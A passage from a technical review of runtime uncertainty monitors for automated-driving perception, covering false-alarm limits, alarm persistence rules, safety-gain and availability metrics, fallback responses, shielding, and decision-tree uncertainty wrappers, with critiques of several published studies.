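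The needless harm c must include the effect of repetition. In the previous example, 1.8 per cent of alarms were correct. Considered alone, each alarm would justify slowing gently, though not braking hard, but a car that slowed down 1,800 times an hour would be unusable.

When the probabilities are not reliable enough for this calculation, engineers can set a limit on false alarms and choose the lowest threshold that meets it. A limit of one false alarm an hour allows an alarm in one of 36,000 correct frames. If false alarms occur independently, engineers need about three hours of correct perception without an alarm to show, at 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is within this limit. They should record those hours separately from the data used to choose the threshold.

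An estimate that hovers around the threshold can make the car switch repeatedly between normal driving and its fallback. Zheng and colleagues call this chattering and attribute it to faults that develop gradually or are ambiguous. Engineers can reduce it by using separate thresholds to start and end the fallback, for example starting it when the estimate reaches 5 per cent and ending it only when the estimate falls below 2 per cent.

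### Waiting for several alarms in a row

Engineers can also reduce false alarms by making the car respond only after several flagged frames in a row. The table applies this to the stopped-car requirement, under which the monitor must raise an alarm within ten frames in 99.9 per cent of hazardous cases. The calculation assumes that the monitor flags 90 per cent of hazardous frames and 5 per cent of correct ones, independently in each frame.

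| Flagged frames required | Frames with a false alarm, per hour | Hazardous cases caught within ten frames | Minimum added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,800 | over 99.99% | none |
| 2 | 90 | 99.99% | 0.1 s |
| 3 | 4.5 | 99.5% | 0.2 s |
| 5 | 0.01 | 88.6% | 0.4 s |

Requiring two flagged frames cuts false alarms by a factor of 20, to 90 an hour, and still meets the 99.9 per cent requirement. Requiring three would cut them to a few an hour but catch too few hazardous cases. If the response is braking, 90 needless interventions an hour are far too many, so this monitor needs a better uncertainty estimate.

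At 40 km/h, the car travels 1.1 metres during each tenth of a second of delay. It has room for that when it is 35 metres from the stopped vehicle, but not when it is already at the last point from which it can stop.

Real false alarms often occur in runs, which makes the method less effective. Suppose the monitor still flags 5 per cent of correct frames, but a flagged frame has an 80 per cent chance of being followed by another, perhaps because of a wet lens. Requiring three flagged frames in a row then leaves false alarms on about 1,150 frames per hour instead of 4.5. Engineers should therefore test such a rule on continuous recordings. A rule that combines the uncertainty values of successive frames can use more information than one that only counts alarms.

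Running several monitors increases false alarms if the car responds to an alarm from any one of them. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes monitors that check the operating conditions, monitors that compare inputs with the training data, and monitors that look for signs that the network itself is failing, and describes them as complementary. But if three independent monitors each have a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the combined rate is almost 3 per cent, so the limit on false alarms has to apply to the whole set.

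### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Guerin and colleagues propose three measures that take the car's response into account. Let S be the safety score accumulated over the rest of a drive after a given frame, and M the progress the car makes on its journey over the same period. Averaged over all test frames,

safety gain = S(with monitor) − S(without monitor)

residual hazard = S(with perfect perception) − S(with monitor)

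availability cost = M(without monitor) − M(with monitor)

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the total hazard of the unmonitored system, so a monitor can only shift hazard from one to the other. Engineers choose how to score S and M and can, for example, penalise a detector more for reading a stop sign as a 30 km/h limit than for reading a 30 km/h limit as 20 km/h.

In the simplest version, S is 0 for a misperception without an alarm and 1 otherwise, while M is 0 for a false alarm and 1 otherwise. The three measures are then the shares of all frames with a caught error, a missed error and a false alarm. The table shows invented results for 1,000 frames with 50 misperceptions.

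| Monitor | Errors caught | False alarms | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never raises an alarm | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Raises one at random in 40% of frames | 20 | 380 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.38 |
| Trained monitor A | 20 | 95 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.095 |
| Trained monitor B | 40 | 760 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.76 |
| Always raises an alarm | 50 | 950 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.95 |

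Monitor B has twice the safety gain of monitor A, but it flags 80 per cent of both the errors and the correct frames. Random alarms in 80 per cent of frames would do just as well on average. Monitor A catches as many errors as the random monitor in the table but raises only a quarter as many false alarms, so its alarms give some information about when the network fails.

### Why a random baseline is needed

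A random monitor has equal detection and false-alarm rates at any threshold, so a trained monitor beats chance if its detection rate is higher than its false-alarm rate. Engineers can calculate the detection rate by dividing the monitor's safety gain by the share of wrong outputs, and the false-alarm rate by dividing its availability cost by the share of correct outputs.

Published results don't always pass this check. Guerin and colleagues tested two simple monitors on a classifier of small everyday photographs, using images with altered brightness. The monitor based on the classifier's own features had a safety gain of 0.074, a residual hazard of 0.251 and an availability cost of 0.154. It therefore flagged about 23 per cent of both the wrong and the correct classifications, as random flagging would. The other monitor used features from a separate network and did somewhat better, flagging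 57 per cent of the wrong classifications and 45 per cent of the correct ones.

Salvi and colleagues included a random monitor in their test on BDD100K driving images. When they counted every missed object as an error, the random monitor had a safety gain of 0.202 and an availability cost of 0.236. A decision tree trained on the operating conditions was not clearly better, with a safety gain of 0.193 and an availability cost of 0.206. Their own rule-based monitor had an availability cost of only 0.014, but its safety gain was 0.018 because it rarely raised an alarm.

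Salvi and colleagues then counted only missed cars directly ahead, which left roughly a dozen hazardous frames. Their monitor caught none of these, while a neural network caught most but had an availability cost of 0.77. They argue that their monitor could add little safety because they had already excluded conditions in which the detector was unreliable. The monitor's safety gain of zero does not support their other conclusion, that it can protect the car without reducing availability.

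Small differences in these results deserve little weight. The sum of safety gain and residual hazard should be the same for every monitor tested on the same detector and frames, yet it ranges from 0.40 to 0.47 for missed objects in general.

### What the vehicle can do

The table compares five responses for a car travelling at 40 km/h. The assumptions are that the planner updates ten times a second, the car brakes at 2.01 m/s², the comfortable rate from the stopped-car example, and a driver needs 5 seconds to take over. The takeover time is only an illustration, since it varies with the driver and the situation.

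| Response | Time to take effect | Harm if the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Widen safety margins | 0.1 s for a new plan | Delay, or no usable path if the margins are too wide |
| Give another sensor more weight | 0.1 s if it is already running | Errors from that sensor, or loss of details only the camera provides |
| Slow to 20 km/h | 2.8 s | Delay and a risk from following traffic |
| Ask the driver to take over | 5 s | A rushed takeover, and a driver who learns to ignore alerts |
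| Stop | 5.5 s | A rear-end collision or a blocked lane |

**Widening the safety margin** is suitable when the error is in an object's position. If the standard deviation of a cyclist's estimated sideways position is 0.5 metres, the planner might leave an extra metre, or two standard deviations. Zheng and colleagues describe a controller that adjusts its safety margin continuously with epistemic uncertainty, which avoids abrupt manoeuvres. They warn that the margin will be too small if the uncertainty estimate is too low. For normally distributed errors, a margin of two standard deviations covers 95 per cent of cases, but only 68 per cent if the true standard deviation is twice the estimate.

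When perception may have missed an object, the planner can instead treat the doubtful area as occupied. Zheng and colleagues report that some fail-safe planners do this by placing phantom obstacles wherever perception has failed. This is cautious, but a false alarm then makes the car avoid or brake for empty road.

**Slowing down** gains time and shortens the stopping distance. With comfortable braking, a car needs 31 metres to stop from 40 km/h but only 8 metres from 20 km/h. The camera also captures more frames of an object before the car reaches it. Slowing from 40 to 20 km/h takes nearly three seconds, so the alarm has to come while the car still has enough road to slow down.

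Another sensor helps only if it measures what the camera no longer can. Lidar, for example, can detect an obstacle in the lane. Zheng and colleagues describe a "Blind Safe Stop" that uses only wheel-speed and steering sensors after a power failure. These sensors measure the car's own movement, so the car can follow a planned path to a stop but cannot detect an obstacle that enters that path.

**A driver takeover** is too slow for the stopped-car scenario. In 5 seconds at 40 km/h, the car travels 56 metres, but it has to begin braking 35 metres from the stopped vehicle. A takeover suits problems that develop slowly, such as thickening fog, and the car should begin slowing while it waits for the driver. Zheng and colleagues describe systems that assess the current risk first and hand over only if the driver can take control safely. Highly automated cars with no human fallback need another response.

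**Stopping** is meant to bring the car to a "minimal risk condition", such as standing still on the hard shoulder. Comfortable braking from 120 km/h takes almost 17 seconds and 276 metres, and the car still has to perceive its surroundings during this time. Some planners therefore keep a checked path to a safe stop ready throughout the drive. Zheng and colleagues caution that such methods often assume other road users follow the traffic rules, and that the stop itself could cause a collision if they don't.

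A car can reduce the risk of responding too late to avoid a collision by preparing before the alarm is certain. In contingency planning, the planner calculates one path for a clear lane and another for a blocked lane, with the same first stretch for both. The car might slow slightly for half a second, then continue or brake once the next frames show whether the lane is clear. A needless alarm then causes only a slight slowdown, and the car is already prepared if the alarm is correct.

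### Results with the vehicle in the loop

Ferreira and colleagues describe simulations in which researchers run the same scenarios with and without a monitor, then count the accidents it prevented and its unnecessary interventions. Frame-by-frame scores can't show how much a monitor improves driving, because each response by the vehicle changes what happens next.

Guerin and colleagues tested a monitor in CARLA, a driving simulator. A pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars, and the car braked when its detector placed a pedestrian in a danger zone ahead. They added faults such as smoke, sun glare and missing pixels to the camera images, in 53 runs of 220 frames each. The monitor triggered an emergency stop if the image contrast fell too low or if the detector's bounding boxes changed implausibly between frames.

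| Evaluation | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection errors in single frames | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

On single frames, the monitor detected three quarters of the errors with few false alarms. In the simulated drives, it prevented only about half of the eight accidents and cut driving time by 80 per cent. This large reduction is unsurprising because any emergency stop ended the run. If each frame independently has a 6.5 per cent chance of triggering a false alarm, the first one comes on average about 15 frames into a 220-frame run.

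The simulated car stopped instantly, which makes the monitor look more effective than it would be with real brakes. But the car never resumed driving after a false alarm, so the results overstate the lost driving time. The monitor checked contrast and plausibility rather than an uncertainty estimate, so the experiment is better evidence of how to evaluate alarms than of how well uncertainty estimates trigger them.

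In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) used perception uncertainty to control a simulated taxiing aircraft that had to follow the runway centreline. Their shield is software that blocks an action unless it is sufficiently likely to be safe. From labelled data, they calculated exact binomial bounds on how often the perception network gives each output at each true position. The shield combines these bounds with the outputs and actions so far to calculate a range of probabilities for each position.

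Their small numerical example shows how this works. Suppose an action is safe only in state 1, and the probability of being in that state is currently between 0.4 and 0.6. The next perception output occurs with a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 in state 1 and 0.2 to 0.4 in state 2. Bayes' rule then gives a lowest probability for state 1 of

(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.54

The highest is 0.87. The shield uses the lowest value, so it allows the action at a threshold of 0.5 and blocks it at 0.6.

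Scarbro and Mangal ran 200 simulations of 20 steps for each setting. A run failed if the aircraft left its permitted position or heading, and got stuck if the shield blocked every action. The table shows each shield at the threshold that gave it the fewest failures.

| Information used by the shield | Failed | Stuck | Finished safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current output only | 8.5% | 91.5% | 0% |
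| Earlier outputs and actions too, with single probability estimates | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
| Earlier outputs and actions too, with probability ranges | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |

The aircraft never finished a run with the shield that had the fewest failures. Using probability ranges instead of single estimates prevented some failures but caused more runs to get stuck. In a separate comparison on another set of simulated perception data, a shield based on conformal prediction failed in 12.5 per cent of runs and got stuck in 85.5 per cent, while the shield with probability ranges failed in 32 per cent and got stuck in 46 per cent.

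The formal guarantee is also modest. With a threshold of 0.95, the guaranteed probability of staying safe over 20 steps is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent, and less on longer drives. A stuck run could be dangerous on a road, because a car whose monitor rejects every available action is still moving. Engineers therefore have to give it a way to stop that doesn't depend on the rejected perception output.

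## Explaining uncertainty by operating conditions

A monitor that estimates uncertainty from conditions people can understand, such as rain, distance or image contrast, can show which conditions make perception unreliable and how often perception fails in them. The simplest design uses a decision tree to sort frames into groups and counts the errors in each group. Other designs use fuzzy rules, which let a frame belong partly to several groups, or a network of conditional probabilities.

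### Model fit, input quality and scope

Kläs and Sembach of Fraunhofer IESE, a German software engineering institute, introduced the decision-tree design in *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* (2019). Their uncertainty wrapper treats the perception network as a black box, so engineers can build the wrapper using only the network's outputs, labels that show which outputs were wrong, and a record of the operating conditions.

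Kläs and Sembach attribute errors to problems with model fit, input quality and scope compliance. Model fit covers the network's own limits, such as those caused by too little training data, and engineers measure it with ordinary tests. Input quality covers the effect of rain, darkness or a dirty lens. Scope compliance covers the chance that the car is using the network somewhere it was never meant to work, such as a country with different signs.

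Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022), in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, illustrate this with a network that reports a 50 km/h sign. The wrapper puts the error probability below 0.3 per cent in dry weather in Mannheim. This upper limit rises to 2.1 per cent at the same spot with 7 millimetres of rain an hour. It is 100 per cent in New York because the city is outside the network's scope.

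The 100 per cent comes from an assumption. Nobody can collect a representative sample of everything outside the scope, so Kläs and Sembach assume that the network is never right there. If *q* is the error probability within the scope and *s* is the probability of being outside it, the combined estimate is

u = 1 − (1 − q)(1 − s)

With q = 2 per cent and s = 1 per cent, u is about 3 per cent.

Engineers can check the scope with fixed limits, such as a boundary on a map. They can also measure how much recent inputs differ statistically from the development data, an approach that Fraunhofer IESE describes. The wrapper cannot respond to a condition that appears in neither the scope check nor the tree.

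### Growing the tree on quality factors

A quality factor is a measurable condition, such as rain or blur, that affects how often the network errs. Engineers build the part of the wrapper that handles these factors in four steps:

1. Run the network on labelled frames and record the quality factors and whether each output was correct.
2. Grow a decision tree that separates frames with many errors from frames with few.
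3. Pass a separate calibration set through the tree and merge leaves that receive too few frames.
4. Count the errors in each remaining leaf and calculate an upper bound on its error rate.

In the second step, the algorithm tries many splits and keeps the one that leaves the purest groups. A common measure of impurity is 2e(1 − e), where e is a group's error rate. For example, 1,000 frames with 200 errors have an impurity of 0.32. A split by distance might give 600 near frames with 30 errors and 400 far frames with 170, which lowers the average impurity to 0.25. A split by rain might give 500 dry frames with 80 errors and 500 wet frames with 120, which leaves the average at about 0.32. The tree would therefore split by distance first. The algorithm then repeats the search within each group.

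The minimum leaf size limits how precise the estimates can be. In a later study of traffic signs, Fraunhofer researchers required at least 200 calibration frames per leaf and a confidence of 99.9 per cent. Under the binomial bound, a leaf with 200 independent frames and no errors supports a claimed error rate no lower than 3.4 per cent. Larger leaves allow stricter claims but combine more varied conditions.

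The network's prediction can also serve as a quality factor. Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* with networks that identify blood cells, and it lowered the Brier score for one cell type from 0.0031 to 0.0029. For traffic signs, the tree could learn that a prediction of "stop" is more reliable than one of "80 km/h".

### One frame through a small tree

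Gerber and colleagues built a wrapper for pedestrian detection in the CARLA driving simulator. They used weather from ten years of German records and pedestrians up to 25 metres away. The detector, YOLOv3, failed to locate the pedestrian adequately in about 28 per cent of cases. A simplified version of their tree has four leaves.

| Distance to pedestrian | Visibility score | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
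| Up to 11.45 m | any | 6% |
| 11.45 to 15.49 m | any | 21% |
| Over 15.49 m | above 0.245 | 39% |
| Over 15.49 m | up to 0.245 | 74% |

For example, a pedestrian 13.5 metres away is within the first split's threshold of 15.49 metres but beyond the second's threshold of 11.45 metres, so the frame reaches the leaf with a 21 per cent error rate. If that leaf held 2,000 independent calibration frames, the upper bound on the error rate at 99.9 per cent confidence would be about 24 per cent. With only 200 frames, it would be about 31 per cent. A 1 per cent chance of being out of scope would raise the 24 per cent bound to about 25 per cent.

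The path through the tree explains the estimate. Here, the pedestrian is between 11.45 and 15.49 metres away, and the detector failed in 21 per cent of such cases. An assessor can repeat the count of these cases. An engineer learns that distance matters, but not why the detector failed in this frame.

The simulator supplied the distance and visibility of every pedestrian, including those the detector missed. On a road, the car doesn't know the distance to a missed pedestrian unless another sensor, such as lidar, measures it. To catch missed objects, engineers therefore need a tree based on factors that the car can measure without a detection, such as rain, sun angle or blur.

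### Hard leaf boundaries

A tree's estimate can jump when a measurement barely changes. A larger tree from Gerber and colleagues assigned an error probability of 16 per cent to a pedestrian at 11.450 metres and 43 per cent to one at 11.451 metres. The detector does not become that much worse within a millimetre, though both figures can be correct averages for their leaves.

If the alarm threshold is 30 per cent, small errors in the measured distance could switch the alarm on and off. Separate thresholds for starting and ending the fallback do not help if a single jump in the estimate crosses both. The monitor could instead hold each alarm for a minimum time or average its estimates over several frames.

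Gerber and colleagues tested five ways to smooth the estimate itself. A random forest averages many trees, each trained on a different sample of the data, so its jumps are smaller. A fuzzy tree sends a frame down several branches with different weights. In one of their examples, the first split has ranges centred on 2.37, 15.14 and 24.42 metres. A pedestrian at 8.76 metres is halfway between the first two centres, so each of those branches gets a weight of 0.5. The first branch leads to a leaf with an error rate of 0.38, and the second divides equally between leaves with 0.08 and 0.24. The estimate is

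0.5 × 0.38 + 0.25 × 0.08 + 0.25 × 0.24 = 0.27

A soft tree does the same with S-shaped weighting curves. The remaining two methods average several fuzzy or several soft trees.

The table shows the results on about 400,000 test cases. Unspecificity is the variance minus the resolution, so lower values are better in every column.

| Method (Gerber and colleagues) | Brier score | Unspecificity | Unreliability |
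|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.122 | 0.121 | 0.001 |
| Random forest | 0.119 | 0.006 | 0.113 |
| Fuzzy tree | 0.136 | 0.013 | 0.123 |
| Several fuzzy trees | 0.138 | 0.004 | 0.134 |
| Soft tree | 0.162 | below 0.001 | 0.162 |
| Several soft trees | 0.163 | below 0.001 | 0.163 |

A monitor that output the average error rate for every case would score 0.203. The decision tree and the random forest both improve on this by about 40 per cent, and the soft trees by about 20.

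Gerber and colleagues conclude that the smoother methods are much less reliable and tend to be overconfident. The way they split the Brier score may explain much of this. A decision tree gives the same estimate to thousands of cases, whereas a smooth method can give almost every case its own value. If each distinct value forms a separate group, most groups contain a single case with an error rate of 0 or 1. The unspecificity then falls to almost zero and nearly the whole score counts as unreliability, as in the last two rows. The comparison would be fairer if the estimates were sorted into the same number of bins for every method. Without this change, only the total Brier scores are comparable.

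Smoothing the splits also makes the estimate harder to explain. A frame follows one path through an ordinary tree, but it can reach up to 256 leaves in a fuzzy tree with eight levels of two-way splits. The random forest's small advantage hardly justifies reading dozens of trees after each alarm. For most monitors, one tree with some smoothing over time seems the better choice.

### Comparison with ensembles and conformal prediction

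A deep ensemble can react to something unusual in a single image, while a wrapper gives all frames in a leaf the same estimate. But engineers cannot tell from disagreement within an ensemble which condition to change, and the disagreement needs calibration before it can be read as an error probability. In a 2021 comparison cited by Gerber and colleagues, Jöckel and Kläs concluded that wrappers are especially useful when conditions are poor, such as when training data are limited. Fraunhofer IESE developed the wrapper and also ran this comparison, so independent tests would be valuable. According to its *AI model with dependable uncertainty estimates*, the institute has since applied the wrapper to an existing component with the automotive engineering company IAV.

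Jöckel and colleagues recommend conformal prediction when a set or range of answers is useful, and the wrapper when the system needs one answer with an error probability. For instance, a planner can leave room for a range of possible pedestrian positions, but it has to follow a single speed limit.

Standard conformal prediction guarantees coverage only on average over all conditions. *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) describes a stricter version, Mondrian conformal prediction, which needs far more data because it calibrates each group on its own set. Engineers could use a wrapper's leaves as these groups. Each leaf would then have its own guaranteed range of answers and a readable description of its conditions.

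### Ten images of one traffic sign

A car usually sees a sign in many frames, and combining them should reduce errors. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) tests this on 1,307 image series from a German traffic sign dataset, each showing a sign in 29 or 30 images as the car approaches.

The researchers added nine simulated quality deficits: rain, darkness, haze, natural and artificial backlight, dirt on the sign, dirt on the lens, a steamed-up lens and motion blur. They drew realistic combinations from German weather records and street locations. Most deficits stayed the same throughout a series, but blur and artificial backlight could change.

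The researchers used 522 series for training and 392 each for calibration and testing. Each calibration and test series appeared in 28 versions with different deficits, and they took ten consecutive images from each version. A majority vote over the images so far decided the class, and the most recent answer broke ties. On average, voting reduced the classification error from 7.9 to 5.6 per cent. After ten images the error was 3.7 per cent.

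### Three rules for combining uncertainties

The vote still needs its own error probability. If three images have estimates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.05, simple fusion rules give very different results.

| Rule | Result | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the estimates | 0.001 | The images share a cause of error, such as dirt on the sign |
| Take the lowest | 0.05 | The lowest estimate is itself too optimistic |
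| Take the highest | 0.2 | One poor early image outweighs many clear later ones |

If the errors are independent, multiplying the three error probabilities gives the probability that all three answers are wrong, which is 0.1 per cent here. But a majority vote can fail when only two are wrong. Under the same assumption, the probability that at least two are wrong is 3.3 per cent, 33 times as high. If the errors share causes, the product is an even less realistic estimate of how often the vote fails.

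Taking the minimum avoids assuming independence but favours the most optimistic estimate. If the true error probability is 10 per cent in every image and the estimates vary between 5 and 15 per cent, the minimum will settle near 5 per cent with enough images. The lowest estimate can also come from an image whose answer lost the vote. If the image with the 0.05 estimate indicated "80 km/h" and the other two indicated "60 km/h", the fused answer would be 60 km/h with an uncertainty of 0.05.

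The maximum is seldom overconfident. However, if the first image was distant and blurred, its uncertainty estimate of 0.2 would remain the maximum even after nine clear images with the same answer. The car might then ignore a sign it had read correctly.

### A wrapper with a memory

Groß and colleagues instead trained a second decision tree to estimate the error probability of the vote. In addition to the current quality factors, the tree uses four values from the series so far. Suppose the answers were 60, 80 and 60, with uncertainties of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.05:

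- The share of answers that agree with the vote is 2/3.
- The length of the series is 3.
- The number of different answers is 2.
- The total certainty of the agreeing answers is 0.9 + 0.95 = 1.85.

The tree learns from labelled series how often the vote is wrong for such values, so it doesn't have to assume independence. The memory clears when the tracker reports a new sign.

| Method (Groß and colleagues) | Brier score | Unreliability | Part due to overconfidence |
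|---|---|---|---|
| Single images, ordinary wrapper | 0.0661 | 0.0009 | 0.000007 |
| Vote, ordinary wrapper | 0.0498 | 0.0011 | 0.000039 |
| Vote, product | 0.0490 | 0.0057 | 0.0056 |
| Vote, maximum | 0.0588 | 0.0100 | 0.0000005 |
| Vote, minimum | 0.0481 | 0.0015 | 0.00018 |
| Vote, wrapper with memory | 0.0356 | 0.0010 | 0 |

A constant estimate equal to the vote's average error rate would have a Brier score of 0.0526. The maximum rule does worse than this baseline, the product and minimum rules improve on it by less than 10 per cent, and the wrapper with memory improves on it by 32 per cent. The Brier score does not show that almost all of the product rule's unreliability comes from understating the probability of error, which is the dangerous direction for a car.

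Most of the gain came from agreement between images. Adding only the share of agreeing answers lowered the Brier score from 0.0498 to 0.0370. Adding the total certainty as well lowered it to 0.0356, the same as with all four values. The estimate remains readable, but the reason for an alarm may now be "the last three answers differed" instead of "heavy rain", and an engineer still has to find out why they differed.

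For 65.9 per cent of cases, the wrapper with memory gave an error probability of at most 0.72 per cent with 99.9 per cent confidence. That confidence deserves some caution because the 109,760 calibration images came from only 392 original series. If each series counted as one independent case, even a leaf with no errors could not support a bound below 1.7 per cent. Versions of a series with different weather add evidence, so the effective number of cases lies between 392 and 109,760. The zero overconfidence on the test series is reassuring, although the researchers built the test set in the same way as the calibration set.

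A car would also have to measure rain, blur and lens dirt with imperfect sensors, whereas the researchers had added these deficits themselves. Like Jöckel and colleagues in the blood-cell study, they left out the scope model because all their images were within the scope, so there is little evidence for that part of the wrapper. The images showed signs that had already been located, so the results do not cover signs that a detector misses.

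An ensemble can also be spread over time. *You can have your ensemble and run it too* (2023) runs only one member of a deep ensemble on each image and combines the outputs over the series. With five members and ten images, each member runs twice, which takes the same computation as running a single network on all ten. In tests on tracked traffic signs, this retained the ensemble's benefits in accuracy and uncertainty estimation. However, the car has to store all the members, and the method gives no readable reason for its estimate.

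### Fuzzy rules from driving images

Kläs and Sembach's tree divides conditions at fixed limits. Salvi and colleagues instead learned groups with gradual boundaries, using a pretrained YOLOv5 detector and images from BDD100K. Removing images with undefined labels left 6,127 for training and 2,626 for validation. They described each image by weather, scene, time of day, blur, low contrast, brightness, clearness and a contrast score.

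The algorithm processes one training image at a time. It first predicts whether the detector makes an error and checks the prediction against the label. If the image resembles an existing group, the algorithm updates that group's centre, spread and rule. Otherwise, it creates a new group for the image. The algorithm also merges or removes groups that contribute little. When new data arrive, engineers can continue this process without starting again.

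An image's membership in a group is

membership = 1 / (1 + d² / σ²)

where d is its distance from the group's centre and σ² describes the group's spread. Membership is 1 at the centre, 0.5 at a distance of σ and 0.1 at 3σ. Engineers have to scale the measurements first, because brightness values above 100 would otherwise overwhelm clearness values below 1.

Each group has a rule of the form "if the conditions resemble this centre, then predict the error with this weighted sum". The "if" part is easy to read, and a representative image can illustrate it. The "then" part has nine coefficients for eight conditions, so it is closer to an ordinary statistical model than to an explanation.

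Training produced ten groups. The rules predicted an error for two and no error for the other eight. Salvi and colleagues turned these results into text for an operational design domain (ODD).

| ODD statement | Values |
|---|---|
| Include weather | Clear, snowy, overcast, partly cloudy |
| Include scene | City street, highway |
| Include time of day | Daytime, dawn or dusk, night |
| Exclude on clear city streets at night | Brightness 18.167, contrast 2.18, clearness 0.12 |
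| Exclude on overcast city streets by day | Brightness 111.2, contrast 3.284, clearness 0.48 |

The text is easy to read but hard to apply. It gives single values instead of ranges and does not mention rain or fog, although neither of the two unreliable groups is rainy or foggy. One training example in the paper has almost the same image values as the first exclusion but is labelled "highway" and "daytime". An engineer should look at the images behind such a rule before adopting it.

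About 87 per cent of the validation images fell within the ODD, but according to the benchmark, the detector still missed at least one object in roughly 40 per cent of them. A rule that predicts "no error" can therefore mean only that frames with errors are less common than correct ones. Printing the error rate next to each rule, as a wrapper does for each leaf, would keep readers from taking "reliable" to mean error-free.

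### The fuzzy monitor as an alarm

Salvi and colleagues compared their monitor with four others on validation images within the ODD. The first table counts any missed object as an error, while the second counts only hazardous misses of a stopped car ahead.

| Monitor, any missed object | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.202 | 0.194 | 0.236 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.185 | 0.290 | 0.208 |
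| Decision tree | 0.193 | 0.221 | 0.206 |
| Neural network | 0.033 | 0.442 | 0.050 |
| Fuzzy rules | 0.018 | 0.397 | 0.014 |

| Monitor, hazardous misses only | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.0015 | 0.0023 | 0.431 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.0022 | 0.0035 | 0.391 |
| Decision tree | 0.0011 | 0.0038 | 0.396 |
| Neural network | 0.0048 | 0.0009 | 0.769 |
| Fuzzy rules | 0.0 | 0.0050 | 0.032 |

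According to the abstract, the fuzzy monitor achieved "a better increase in safety" than the other monitors while maintaining availability. The tables support only the claim about availability. The fuzzy monitor has the lowest availability cost in both tables, but also the lowest safety gain. For hazardous misses, its safety gain is 0.0 and its residual hazard is the highest of the five monitors. According to the discussion, naive Bayes has the highest safety gain for hazardous misses, but the neural network's gain is more than twice as large.

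The scores are weak evidence that the fuzzy monitor does slightly better than chance. Dividing them by the shares of wrong and correct frames gives a flag rate of about 4.2 per cent for frames with a missed object and 2.5 per cent for the others. But the same calculation gives 51 and 39 per cent for the random monitor, which should flag both equally often, so the figures are inconsistent.

The monitor's failure to catch any hazardous miss is also weak evidence. A monitor that flagged 3.2 per cent of frames at random would catch none of the 11 hazardous frames about 70 per cent of the time. Engineers would need many more hazardous frames to tell whether the rules help.

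On this evidence, the fuzzy rules are more useful for finding conditions that engineers should investigate than for triggering a fallback.

### What the bound of 0.00051 per frame means

Salvi and colleagues also used the groups in a safety case for the stopped-car scenario. They kept Salay and colleagues' assumption of one stopped car every 500 metres, which at 40 km/h and ten frames a second amounts to 0.0022 stopped cars per frame. For the eight groups within the ODD, they calculated a hazardous-miss rate of 0.232, including a margin for sampling error. They then assumed that every such miss causes a crash:

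0.0022 × 0.232 × 1 = 0.00051 per frame

A crash in this scenario requires 14 consecutive misses, so this figure is not a collision rate. If it were, a car processing 36,000 frames an hour would crash about 18 times an hour, or once every 2.2 kilometres, which is implausible. If misses were independent, a miss rate of 0.232 would produce 14 misses in a given run of 14 frames about once in 770 million runs.

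Real misses are not independent, so that calculation does not give the collision rate either. A stop from 40 km/h takes up to 55 frames, and a miss rate of 0.232 means almost 13 misses per stop on average. If misses always came in unbroken runs of 14, about nine stops in ten would contain such a run, and the published figure would be too low.

The 0.232 is also hard to reconcile with the benchmark, where only about 0.5 per cent of frames contained a hazardous miss. The two calculations may define a hazard differently or divide by different totals. An assessor should resolve this discrepancy before accepting either number, because they differ more than 40-fold.

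### A Bayesian network for automated parking

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance start from a hazard instead of a table of past errors. For their self-parking car, they convert the fault tree for hitting a pedestrian into a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity and arrows lead to it from the quantities that affect it. Each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of those quantities' values.

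Converting a fault tree to a Bayesian network makes each event a node. Where the tree joins causes with "and", the basic conversion multiplies their probabilities. Where it joins them with "or", the conversion uses the probability that at least one occurs. A Bayesian network can also represent shared causes, such as speed. Suppose the car drives fast half of the time, and late detection and late braking each have a probability of 0.2 at high speed and 0.05 at low speed. Averaged over both speeds, each has a probability of 0.125, and multiplying these gives 0.016 for both together. Multiplying the probabilities at each speed and then averaging the results gives 0.021, about a third higher.

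The network combines these conditions with evidence about the detector. One node represents model uncertainty, which Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance estimate with Monte Carlo dropout. Other nodes represent how completely the training data cover the relevant scenarios and how thoroughly developers tested the detector. While the car is driving, software enters the current weather, road type and speed, and the network calculates the probability that the detector is working safely.

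A reduced example with invented numbers shows the calculation. Detection depends on fog and on whether the dropout runs disagree.

| Fog | Disagreement between runs | Probability of reliable detection |
|---|---|---|
| None | Low | 0.99 |
| None | High | 0.90 |
| Dense | Low | 0.90 |
| Dense | High | 0.60 |

If disagreement is high and a sensor reading gives an 80 per cent probability of dense fog, the result is 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.66. An engineer can set the fog to "none", see the result rise to 0.90 and conclude that, in this model, fog accounts for most of the doubt. If the fog sensor fails, the network can use how common fog is there instead, whereas an ordinary decision tree needs a special rule for missing measurements.

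Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance report the average of the result and its variance, which they use as a measure of uncertainty. If the final node has only two states, "safe" and "unsafe", the variance adds no information, because it is always p(1 − p), where p is the probability of either state. For a probability of 0.66, the variance would be 0.22 whether that probability came from ten observations or ten thousand.

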